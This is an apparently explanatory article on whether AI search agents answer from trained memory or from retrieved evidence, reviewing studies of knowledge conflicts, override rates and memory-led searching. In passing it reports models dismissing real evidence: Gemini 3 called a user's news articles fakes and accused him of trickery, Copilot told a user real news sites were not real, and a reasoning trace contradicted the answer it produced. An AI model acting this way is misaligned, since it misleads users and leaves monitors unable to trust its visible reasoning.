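# When AI agents answer from memory instead of the evidence they retrieve

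## What does it mean for an answer to come from memory rather than evidence?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good, and a great deal of factual knowledge ends up in the weights along the way. What a model can state from its weights alone, with nothing supplied to read, is its parametric memory, or memory for short. (Some AI products also use the word for notes that an assistant saves between sessions. Those notes are text, which the model has to read like any other text.)

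A model's context is all the input it has when it answers: the question, any instructions, documents, and the words it has already written. Its memory is limited to what it learned from its training data, but its context can include newer information, so developers give models search tools that fetch passages from the web or a document collection. Retrieved evidence means the passages returned by a search that bear on the question.

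A search agent is a model that reasons about a question, issues a search query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training such agents, describes one run as a sequence of reasoning, search actions, retrieved text and a final answer. That sequence is the trace, the visible record that a user or a monitoring program can inspect. It can be long. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), the agents had up to 20 rounds of tool use, and each page they opened could add 6,000 characters.

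An agent can answer from memory even when its trace is full of searches. What the model learned in training is still in its weights after it retrieves the pages, and nothing in the agent's loop forces it to use one source over the other.

### Evidence dependence

The idea that an answer came from a page is easiest to make precise as a counterfactual, meaning that the model would have given a different answer if it had been given a different page. Let M(q, e) be the answer that model M gives to question q with evidence e in its context. The answer depends on e, relative to an alternative e′, when M(q, e) ≠ M(q, e′). The alternative might be no page at all, or the same page with one name changed. Evidence dependence is the degree to which the answer would change under such edits. It is a matter of degree partly because models usually choose words with some randomness, so a single changed answer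 may be due to chance.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) includes a small example that asks where the founder of the Cedar Museum was born. One passage states that Mara Lin founded the museum, and a second gives her birthplace. Given both passages, the two systems the paper compares answered "Bellhaven". Without the second passage, the text no longer supports that answer, so a system that relies on the text should stop giving it. One of them did, replying that the evidence identified the founder but not where she was born. A model that had learned the birthplace in training could have kept answering "Bellhaven".

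Cheng and colleagues measure whether an answer relies on retrieved evidence by taking the context just before the final answer and deleting every block of retrieved text. The question, the search history and the model's reasoning stay in place, and the model then completes the answer again. If the new answer differs by more than capitals, articles, punctuation or spacing, the original counts as reliant on the evidence. The remaining reasoning may already contain a name copied from a deleted page, so an answer that came from the page can survive the deletion. This seems to matter little for the short factual questions they used, since 93–96% of the verdicts stayed the same in checks that also removed the reasoning or that matched the way the model picked its words. Deleting text also leaves an unusual input, which may itself change the answer, and Cheng and colleagues concede that their measure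 may include some of this effect.

An agent can open a page without its answer depending on what it read there. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace a data fault to its root cause, tested for this dependence. Each time an agent first reached a piece of evidence on the reference path, the test replaced what it would have seen with an access-restricted notice. Only a modest share of the well-grounded diagnoses changed. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere, though the benchmark did not establish that. An unchanged answer is therefore weak proof of memory unless the edit removes every copy of the evidence.

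### One question and three pages

Suppose someone asks a search agent who runs a certain company. The company is invented. In training the model met many articles with A as chief executive, and with its search tool off it answers A. The search returns a single page. The page may give A as the chief executive, it may give B, or it may be an article about the company's new headquarters with no word on who runs it. Two idealised models, one working purely from memory and the other purely from the page, would answer like this:

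| What the page contains | Answer from memory only | Answer from the page only |
|---|---|---|
| A is chief executive | A | A |
| B is chief executive | A | B |
| Nothing about the chief executive | A | The page does not settle it |

Real models fall somewhere between the two columns, and the same model may behave differently from one question to the next.

When memory and context disagree, the disagreement is called a knowledge conflict. If the model gives its memorised answer despite contrary evidence on the page, that is an override. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that overrides are more likely the more exposure the model had to the fact in training, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for exposure. An override isn't always a mistake. In one of that paper's examples, a document credits the film *Supercock* to the director David Nutter, while the model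 learned in training that Gus Trikonis directed it. Nutter is the right answer if the user asks what the document states, and Trikonis is right if the user asks what the model learned in training. An override can also correct a false page, but only if the model has memorised the fact. *DeepStress* (2026) gave search agents only false documents about the fact in question, and they still got many questions right on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. On BrowseComp-Plus, which is built around much more obscure facts, the same treatment reduced scores almost to zero.

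If the page has nothing on the chief executive and the model answers A anyway, it has answered without evidence. The same thing happens when the agent never searches. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The model's training data ended in September 2024. Two days after the raid, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the answers differed because of an automated decision about whether to search.

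An agent can also search for evidence and then not use it. Pagadala and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an internal assistant to recheck a refund rule it got wrong. The assistant might find the governing policy in its search results but never open it, or it might read the policy and still repeat the old answer. The employee gets the same wrong rule either way, but the first failure is an answer without evidence and the second is an override, and they need different fixes. In their experiments, the model often didn't open the right page even when it was at the top of the results. But Pagadala and colleagues had placed the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation, so the error's persistence can't be attributed entirely to memory.

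### When memory and the page agree

In the remaining case, the page gives A, and the agent answers A and cites the page. A reader who follows the citation finds A there, and A does run the company. Memory and evidence both support the answer, and either would have been enough. The model may have taken the name from the page, or it may have been going to write A whatever the page contained. Checking the answer against its source can't show which happened, because the answer is the same in both cases.

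In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) focus on this case. They point out that existing faithfulness checks look for output that visibly contradicts the document, and there is no contradiction here. They also argue that the case is common, because the collections that search tools draw on often contain documents that models trained on. Even a small model can answer some questions from memory. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Cheng and colleagues started from answered 14% of one standard question set correctly with no retrieval. Yu and colleagues look for a trace of prior exposure in the model's internal activity, but they state that their method does not certify which source produced any particular answer. A model that saw a document in training may still read it afresh when it appears in its context.

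The counterfactual definition is also harder to apply when the page and the model's memory both give the answer A. If the page is deleted, a model that had been reading it may still answer A from memory, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the page in the original run. Changing A to B on the page is more informative, because a model that follows the page will now answer B. But this only shows how the model treats a page that conflicts with its memory, and the same model might ignore a page that agrees with its memory.

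While A runs the company, an agent that reads the pages it retrieves and one that answers from memory will both give correct, well-cited answers, so the difference matters little. It matters once the board replaces A with B and the search returns a page with the news, because the first agent will name B and the second will still name A.

### Searching from a guess

The example of the three pages covers a single step, but agents often take dozens. A harder question might be which former naval officer runs the company that bought a certain ferry line. One agent searches for the sale of the ferry line, learns the buyer's name from an article and then looks up who runs that company. Another writes in its reasoning, before any search, that this sounds like A, and then uses its queries to look up A's naval career and acquisitions. The second agent is doing memory-led search, which means searching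 to confirm a guess it already has.

To distinguish memory from evidence in an agent's trace, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) checks where the key information in each search query first appeared. A query is model-originated if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For every agent the study traced, more than half of the queries were model-originated.

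An agent can let memory guide its search and still give an answer that depends on evidence. The second agent may find that A never served in the navy and drop the guess. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* gives some support for this distinction. The 2026 study ran several agents on the BrowseComp-Plus questions and identified 366 on which some agents had retrieved the key document and others had not. Agents with the document answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and agents without it 2.2%, so memory alone almost never produced the correct answer on those questions. Memory may still have helped the successful agents choose their queries, which the study acknowledges it cannot rule out. The result also tells us little about questions where every agent found the document, since memory and the document may well have each been enough to produce some of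 those answers.

### When the refusal is in the open

Reliance on memory can also be obvious. On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying the model with early access. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), and it would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google image results, it called them fakes and cited small details in the thumbnails as "dead giveaways" of AI generation. In Karpathy's account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With it on, the model looked up the date, accepted it and apologised.

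This is one anecdote, and Karpathy suspected that the early version came with an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts ahead of the conversation), which may have contributed to the confusion. The evidence also came from the user, not from a search. Still, it is a clear example of a knowledge conflict, because anyone reading the transcript could see the articles and see that the model wrongly rejected them. In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro* (May 2026), Coleman similarly reports giving Microsoft's Copilot links to news stories about the capture and being told that the sites were not real.

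A model may also dismiss evidence in its reasoning but still use it in its answer. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a February 2026 test in which Gemini 3, this time with search on, was asked who leads the Department of War. It correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning text said of the search results, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." The department took that name in 2025, after the model's training data ended, so the answer almost certainly depended on the pages dismissed in the reasoning. The answer alone gave no sign of this conflict, and a reader who trusted the reasoning would have expected the model to disregard the search results. It is therefore harder to establish what a reasoning trace proves than Karpathy's transcript suggests.

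A person or program monitoring a search agent has to judge from the visible record whether the retrieved pages determined the answer or the model would have given the same answer without them. If the record is consistent with both, the monitor needs to know what further test could distinguish them.

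## When do models keep a memorised answer against a contradicting document?

Two early studies of knowledge conflicts seem to contradict each other. In 2021, researchers changed the names in passages and found that question-answering models often still gave the answer from their training. In 2023, another group gave models fluent passages that argued for a different answer, and the models nearly always accepted it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that models answered from memory about 47% of the time in the first study and from the document about 96% of the time in the second. Later work suggests that neither result was a mistake, and that seemingly minor details of a test can determine which result a researcher gets.

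### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used questions that came with passages containing the answers. One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and its passage states that the country declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. When a program replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and left the rest of the passage unchanged, the model still answered "Germany".

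They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Let o be the share of those questions for which it gave the original answer after the swap, and s the share for which it gave the substitute. The memorisation ratio is then

M = o / (o + s)

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither name, and there were many of those, so a ratio of 30% doesn't mean that the model answered from memory on 30% of the questions. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also points out that a low ratio may mean either that the model follows documents or that it never knew the original answer.

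The 47% figure is a later summary. Longpre and colleagues reported separate results for each test set and model size, and these varied widely. For their main model, the ratio was 29.5% on questions it had trained on, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On the familiar material, it rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It was also higher for models trained with less relevant passages, which makes sense, because a model gains little from reading passages that rarely contain the answer. The models were all small by today's standards, and the researchers had trained them specifically to answer such questions.

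Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the conflict too easy to dismiss. When "London" replaced "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the rest of the sentence, including a mention of the Washington Monument, still pointed to the old answer, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." So Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write whole new passages supporting the opposing answer. One gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and adds that the government's official website lists it as the capital.

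They also took more care to establish what each model remembered. They first asked the model for an answer and supporting background without a document, then showed it the background it had written and dropped the question if its answer changed. In the main test, the model chose between its memorised answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

The models often kept their memorised answers against passages with swapped names, as in the 2021 study, but rarely against fluent passages. When every passage opposed the memorised answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA, a set of questions drawn from the Wikidata database, was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM2. The often-quoted 96% matches the ChatGPT result. Xie and colleagues also read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its memorised answer against a fluent passage, and attributed 34 of them to an ambiguous passage,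 a common-sense question or a leading question.

Their comparison used the same models for both kinds of passage, so it is better evidence for the effect of coherence than the gap between the 2021 and 2023 papers, which also differ in models, training and questions. It doesn't isolate coherence completely, because a passage written from scratch may also be more assertive than an edited one, or offer more support for its claim.

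### Before and after the model has answered

In May 2026, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* proposed reconciling the older results by distinguishing three regimes. In the first, the model sees one contradicting document and nothing prompts its own answer, so the quality of the document should matter most. In the second, the model has both its own answer and the document in view, and the outcome should depend on how well it knows the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

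To test this, the study used 450 PopQA questions, with 150 each about obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The contradicting document was always a single sentence, with a wrong name taken from other questions of the same type. Five models answered each question under four conditions:

- the question alone;
- the contradicting sentence, then the question;
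- a reminder of the answer the model had given earlier, followed by the sentence and the question, all in one message;
- a two-turn conversation with the model's earlier answer in place as its own turn, after which a new message announced that a source disagreed, gave the sentence and asked again.

These conditions took 8,970 model calls. Another 1,000 calls, on 100 of the questions, compared telling the model to use only the document with telling it to use only its own knowledge. The table shows closed-book accuracy, then the share of answers that followed the contradicting sentence.

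| Model | Correct with no document | Sentence alone | After a reminder | After its own turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

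Four of the five models accepted a single false sentence almost every time. After committing to an answer in the conversation, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the same sentences about 14 percentage points less often. DeepSeek's rate fell by more than 40 points, and Gemini's hardly changed.

Some responses that don't follow the sentence don't repeat the memorised answer either, so they aren't overrides. In the two-turn condition, DeepSeek gave neither its old answer nor the new one 25.5% of the time, and kept its memorised answer in only about a fifth of cases. The other models gave neither answer between 0.7% and 5.9% of the time, which puts the override rate for Claude and GPT-5.5 somewhere between 9% and 15%.

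The models' closed-book accuracy (first column) was between 40% and 62%, so many of the "memorised" answers in this experiment were wrong guesses, and a model that drops a wrong guess hasn't abandoned a correct memory. After a reminder of its earlier answer, Llama followed the sentence 83.0% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 56.6% if it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

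It is also unclear what caused the drop in the two-turn condition. The paper attributes it to the presence of the model's own words in the conversation. But the new message also warned that a source disagreed, which might by itself make a model more careful. The one-message reminder barely affected GPT-5.5, which fits the paper's explanation, but that prompt also lacked the warning. A two-turn conversation without the warning would have separated the two possible causes.

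The experiment also didn't vary how coherent the document was. The paper relies on the earlier studies for that part of its account, mainly on the contrast between swapped names and fluent passages.

### How often the fact appeared in training

In the two-turn condition of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, with page views again used as a proxy for exposure, Claude followed the contradicting sentence 95.3% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.7% for well-known ones. The rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama. It again barely changed for Gemini, from 96.0% to 94.5%.

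The study also fitted a regression to the individual answers. Its outcome is the odds of following, meaning the number of times a model followed the sentence divided by the number of times it kept its answer:

log(odds of following) = a + b × log(page views + 1)

The coefficient b on log page views ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, so each one-unit increase in log page views cut the odds of following the document by 31–40%. When the models saw only the contradicting sentence, popularity had a clear effect only on Llama, which followed the sentence 94.7% of the time for obscure subjects and 72.0% for well-known ones. For the other models, popularity made little difference unless their own answer was already in the conversation.

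*Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a larger study of 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download, found the pattern less reliable. The study used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Seventeen models were clearly more likely to give the memorised capital for countries that people write about more often. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two of the larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may have learned even rarely mentioned capitals thoroughly, so frequency would no longer predict how strong a memory is. Or their measure, which counts how often a country's name appears in general text, may not match what those models trained on.

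Larger models kept memorised answers more often overall, in line with the 2021 result. This is partly because small models memorise fewer answers. Without a document, none of the GPT-2 models or smaller Pythia models correctly named the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answers to keep.

Comparing events before and after a model's training cutoff gives a sharper test, because the model can hardly remember the later ones. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, November 2026) paired 3,629 questions about dated events with passages that supported a false answer. The standard prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they disagreed. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 42.7% of the questions about events before its cutoff and 92.0% of those about later events. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 33.9% and 80.5%. Three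 other models gave the false answer to about 80% of the questions even when the events came before their cutoffs.

The passages in this experiment are false, so the model is always right to override them. GPT-5.1 gave the correct answer despite the false passage on at least 958 of the 1,827 older questions. This override rate is far higher than in the 2026 PopQA study, even though Lai and Huang used longer and more fluent documents. The most likely reason is that they invited the model to disagree in their prompt.

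### Whether the fact changes over time

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2025 conference keynote (Augenstein, 2025), compared facts that never change, facts that change with time and facts that people dispute. Contradicting passages shifted the models most on the facts that never change. One would hope for the reverse, with models giving up outdated facts more readily than fixed ones. Whether a fact was changeable predicted resistance better than its popularity did. The study measured how far a passage shifted a model's distribution of likely answers, so the result doesn't directly show how often models kept their memorised answers.

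*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested for the same effect, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry as a proxy for instability. The edit count had no predictive value once the analysis controlled for popularity. But most of the paper's questions are about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, and many edits to an entry can be unrelated to the fact in question. The null result is therefore weak evidence about facts that do change, such as office-holders or prices.

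If Augenstein's finding holds for current models, it is a problem for search agents, since people often search because a fact may have changed. In the earlier example of a company that replaces its chief executive, the outdated name would appear often in the training data, and it would also be the kind of answer that models are least likely to change when a document contradicts it.

### Coherence, length and number of documents

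Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed the effect of a fluent passage on a much wider range of models. When they replaced a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the document's answer became more likely in all 31 models. The median gain was 19 percentage points, and gains ranged from 1 to 57.

As a control, they inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the bare false statement and the question. For one mid-sized Pythia model, 128 tokens of this irrelevant text raised the rate of document-based answers from 29% to 93%. In the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by up to 39 points. At least in Pythia, then, some of the apparent effect of a coherent passage may come from the extra text alone.

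Plausibility has a more consistent effect. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, showed GPT-5.2 a passage but asked it to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So a model can ignore an implausible document much more easily than a plausible one, even when told to ignore both.

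Real searches return several pages, which often disagree. Xie and colleagues found that models relied much more on memory when they were given passages on both sides. With one passage for the memorised answer and one against it, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio rose from 3.7% to 43.0% and GPT-4's from 8.9% to 65.4%. With one passage for and two against, GPT-4 still chose its memorised answer about half the time. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects when it was given passages on both sides. The order of the passages strongly affected some models. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage came first, while GPT-4 was almost unaffected.

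ChatGPT was also less likely to accept a contradicting document when it was short. When Xie and colleagues cut the opposing passage down to a bare statement of its answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%. Cutting the passage that agreed with ChatGPT's memory made almost no difference. This could matter for agents that read only the brief extracts on a results page, although a search extract usually contains more than a bare answer.

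When all the documents contradict a model's memory, having more of them makes the model unlikely to keep its memorised answer, but it sometimes still does. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found memorisation ratios of 2–15% even when its researchers altered every passage in a set. When they altered only some of the passages, the models leaned towards the original answer.

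Search agents usually face the mixed case, because old pages stay online after the facts change and new pages often repeat the old fact to correct it. An article about a company's new chief executive, for example, will normally name the previous one. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kortukov and colleagues that used real documents. Models in that study took up new information more reliably than synthetic tests had suggested, but they were more likely to keep a wrong memorised answer if it appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing.

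### The wording of the task

The prompt's instructions had the largest effect in the 2026 PopQA study (last column of the table above). When told to use only the document, the models followed its false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed the same sentence between 6% and 71% of the time. The subject's popularity still had an effect under the second instruction, with Claude following the false sentence in 11.8% of the cases about obscure subjects and in none about well-known ones. Llama and DeepSeek complied with that instruction far less than Claude did, and DeepSeek followed the false sentence more often than not.

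A high rate of following contradicting documents is, on its own, poor evidence that a model can't keep its memorised answer. When the instruction changed, Gemini followed the contradicting sentence only 11.8% of the time, though it did so in nearly every other condition.

Instructions to follow the document don't always work as well. Sun and colleagues told models to ignore their own beliefs and answer from the passage, but GPT-5.2 still scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. The results may differ from the PopQA study's because copying a name out of one plain sentence is easier than interpreting a strange passage. Consistent with this explanation, conflict did almost no harm when Sun and colleagues only asked the models to extract a sentence. The effect also seems to be mild when models turn supplied data into prose. *Do LLMs Make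 More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower, on a five-point scale, than texts based on true data when graded by one model, though the effect was three to four times as large when graded by another.

A prompt that seems neutral can also favour one source. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told the model to verify whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to treat it as the primary basis for its decision. GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers about older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. With that prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost to planted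 ones, and its accuracy with true passages barely fell.

The same warning helped much less with recent events. An instruction to trust memory is of limited use when the model has no memory of the event. On a set of recent events, the warning reduced o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 75.2% and lowered its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

Changing only the wording of the prompt can reverse a result. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when asked an ordinary question. It gave the memorised capital 95.0% of the time when the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence, "Of course, the capital of" followed by the country's name. This is an extreme case, since people don't usually start a chatbot's answer for it. The researchers also ran every model as a plain text completer, without the formatting that chat models expect,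 and allowed at most ten tokens of output, which leaves a reasoning model no room to reason. Still, the difference shows that an override rate measured with a single prompt template shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

### From test prompts to search agents

No model in these experiments searched for its own evidence, judged a website's reputation or opened a second page to check the first. Researchers used programs to generate most of the conflicts, and many of the documents were only a sentence or a paragraph long.

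Some of the false answers were also absurd. The random swaps in the PopQA study made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. They also credited *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, to John Farrow, a film director who had died decades earlier. A model could reject such claims because they are implausible, as well as because it has memorised a different answer. Removing all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted a single contradicting sentence weakened the effect of popularity on its answers, but the effect remained significant.

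Augenstein's group compared synthetic conflicts with documents that a search had retrieved for fact-checking. The real documents seldom contradicted the models' memory, and models rejected them less often than the synthetic tests would suggest. Other differences between the tests and real use would make models rely less on documents. The same work found that models follow long documents less closely, and web pages are much longer than the passages in most of these tests. An agent also tends to collect pages that disagree, and Xie and colleagues saw the most reliance on memory when sources disagreed.

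The best recent evidence with plausible documents comes from Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. In November 2026 they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no document, so the models really did know the answers. For each one, a language model wrote a passage in support of the most credible wrong option. Most answers followed the passage. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 held on to their memorised answers most often. The models resisted best on an older benchmark, FaithEval, whose false claims are much more obvious. (Whether the models also told the reader about the conflict is a separate question.)

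The studies suggest that outright override is the exception in current models when they have one plausible document and no instruction to prefer their own knowledge. The three closed models in the PopQA study did it at most 2–3% of the time when given a lone sentence. Override is considerably more common for well-known facts once the model has given its own answer. Claude and GPT-5.5 then did not follow the sentence in more than a quarter of cases. The rate can exceed half if the model knows the event and the prompt asks for the answer it believes. The studies don't support a single figure for search agents, but because real conflicts are rare, the share of all searches that end in an override is probably smaller than any of these rates.

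However, an agent's situation can resemble the two-turn condition, one of those in which override was more common. In that condition, a model saw the contradicting sentence after giving its own answer. Similarly, if an agent writes before its first search that the chief executive is probably A, and a page then names B, the earlier statement is still in its context when it reads the page.

The experiment only partly resembles an agent's situation. An agent's early guess is often tentative, while the models in the experiment had given a plain answer, and the study lists hedged commitments as untested. The agent also receives no message that a source disagrees. It may have several pages that name B, which should make it more likely to change its answer.

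Lai and Huang tried something similar. Their prompt told o4-mini to settle on an answer from its own knowledge, then read the passage, and keep its answer if the two conflicted. The model adopted 84.1% of the false answers, slightly more than the 82.3% under the standard prompt. But they ran this test only on events after the model's training data ended, so it seldom had an answer of its own to keep. The model also settled on its answer internally, so its context didn't contain a written answer, whereas an agent's trace would.

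If the prior-commitment account is right, agents should override retrieved documents most often when the fact is well known and they wrote down an answer before their first search. A researcher could test this by giving the same agent the same contradicting page twice, once with the early guess left in its reasoning and once with it removed.

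## Do search agents discover answers or confirm their own guesses?

An agent that writes down a guess before its first search can either follow the clues in the question or look for pages that support its guess. In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* argued that current agents mostly look for support, and that their searches go wrong when no page provides it. The main experiments behind this argument used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators have marked the documents that support each answer, so researchers can check whether an agent retrieved the evidence, or remove it.

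### Where the queries come from

More than half of every agent's queries were model-originated, meaning they started from the model's own reasoning, and that share grew as a search went on. It was above 60% in the later rounds, according to the paper. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, describes the paper's chart as showing 70–80%.

The researchers also measured how much of the supporting evidence agents retrieved was actually used. They counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, GLM-5.1 used 24.7% of its supporting evidence, MiniMax M2.5 30.8%, Kimi-K2.5 31.5% and DeepSeek v3.2 32.2%. The researchers concluded that the models' own hypotheses drive the search and that retrieved documents do little to redirect it.

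A query can be model-originated, however, without testing a guess about the final answer. *AgentIR* (2026), which presents a retrieval method for search agents, describes an agent trying to identify a musical artist. Its searches had established that an award mentioned in the question was a Grammy. It then reasoned that a country that joined the EU in 1995 must be Sweden, Finland or Austria, and that a genre with a "euphoric finale" was probably progressive house. Both inferences were right. A query for Swedish progressive house artists with a Grammy would combine the retrieved fact with two inferences from memory. It would probably count as model-originated, because "Swedish" and "progressive house" first appeared in the model's reasoning, even though the agent had no artist in mind yet.

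The rise during a run may also look more significant than it is. A name that first appeared in the model's reasoning still counts as model-originated in every later query that uses it, even after a page has confirmed it. Unsuccessful runs also have a large effect on any count of queries because they are long. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* ran six agents on the same questions and found that unsuccessful runs were 1.9–2.9 times as long as successful ones. Depending on the agent, 78–94% of search steps turned up no new evidence. When its searches return nothing useful, an agent can base its next query only on the question and its own ideas.

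Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, used a finer measure than the May study, whose two categories don't cover words that come from the question. They traced each word of a query to the user's question, the agent's earlier queries or the documents it had retrieved, and attributed a word to memory only if it appeared in none of these. They then made research questions vaguer by removing details such as dates and places or replacing technical terms with everyday ones, and gave the original and vaguer versions to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools.

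When the questions were vaguer, the agents based their search queries less on the question and more on memory, but no more on the documents they had found. They filled the gaps with their own assumptions, often without asking the user for the missing details. Their answers met the users' needs less well, but the documents they cited supported their claims about as often as before. In this experiment, memory affected what the agents searched for more than whether their sources supported what they wrote.

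Searching from a guess can work well or badly. One question in the six-agent study gave clues to a state, and the answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, made every remaining clue fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another until it reached Idaho. On another question the outcomes were reversed. GLM 5.1 fixed on the right person and confirmed the details in 19 turns, while Kimi K2.6 ran 90 searches, tried dozens of unrelated guesses and never found the person.

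A wrong guess matters mainly if the agent keeps it after meeting contrary evidence. Pagadala and colleagues tested whether models do this by putting a model's own wrong answer into the conversation and then supplying passages that contained the right one. Even when the earlier answer was worded confidently, Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss repeated it in only 0.6–3.0% of responses. Nemotron, a smaller model from Nvidia, repeated it in 27.5%.

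When the models had to find the evidence themselves, a wrong guess did more damage. It raised the share of answers that matched the guess from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Nemotron ended on the wrong guess in 21 runs and didn't retrieve the page with the answer in any of them. Qwen3.5 ended on the wrong guess in ten runs. The page was in its search results in eight of those, but it opened the page in only three. In most of these runs, the agent kept the wrong guess because it never read the page with the answer.

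The low evidence-use rates show that much of the evidence agents retrieve has no visible effect soon afterwards, not that agents ignored the evidence in two-thirds of their answers. GLM 5.1 used only a quarter of the supporting evidence it retrieved in the May study, but it answered 74.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in the six-agent study. Both figures can be right because the evidence-use rate counts retrievals, not questions. Agents often retrieve the same document again. After they had first found a page with the answer, 58–74% of their later search steps brought up nothing new. A document may also support a clue that the agent only takes up four or five rounds later.

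### Searching with the evidence removed

In the study's other main experiment, the researchers removed from the search index every document that supported the answer, leaving irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The search tool otherwise worked as usual. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of the same models answering without tools. Each model had four attempts at each question, and its score is the share of questions it got right at least once.

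| Model | No tools | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did much worse with the search tool than without it. *LiveBrowseComp* presents this as further evidence that agents use search to confirm their own guesses. On this reading, an agent guesses from memory, searches for support and goes wrong when it finds none.

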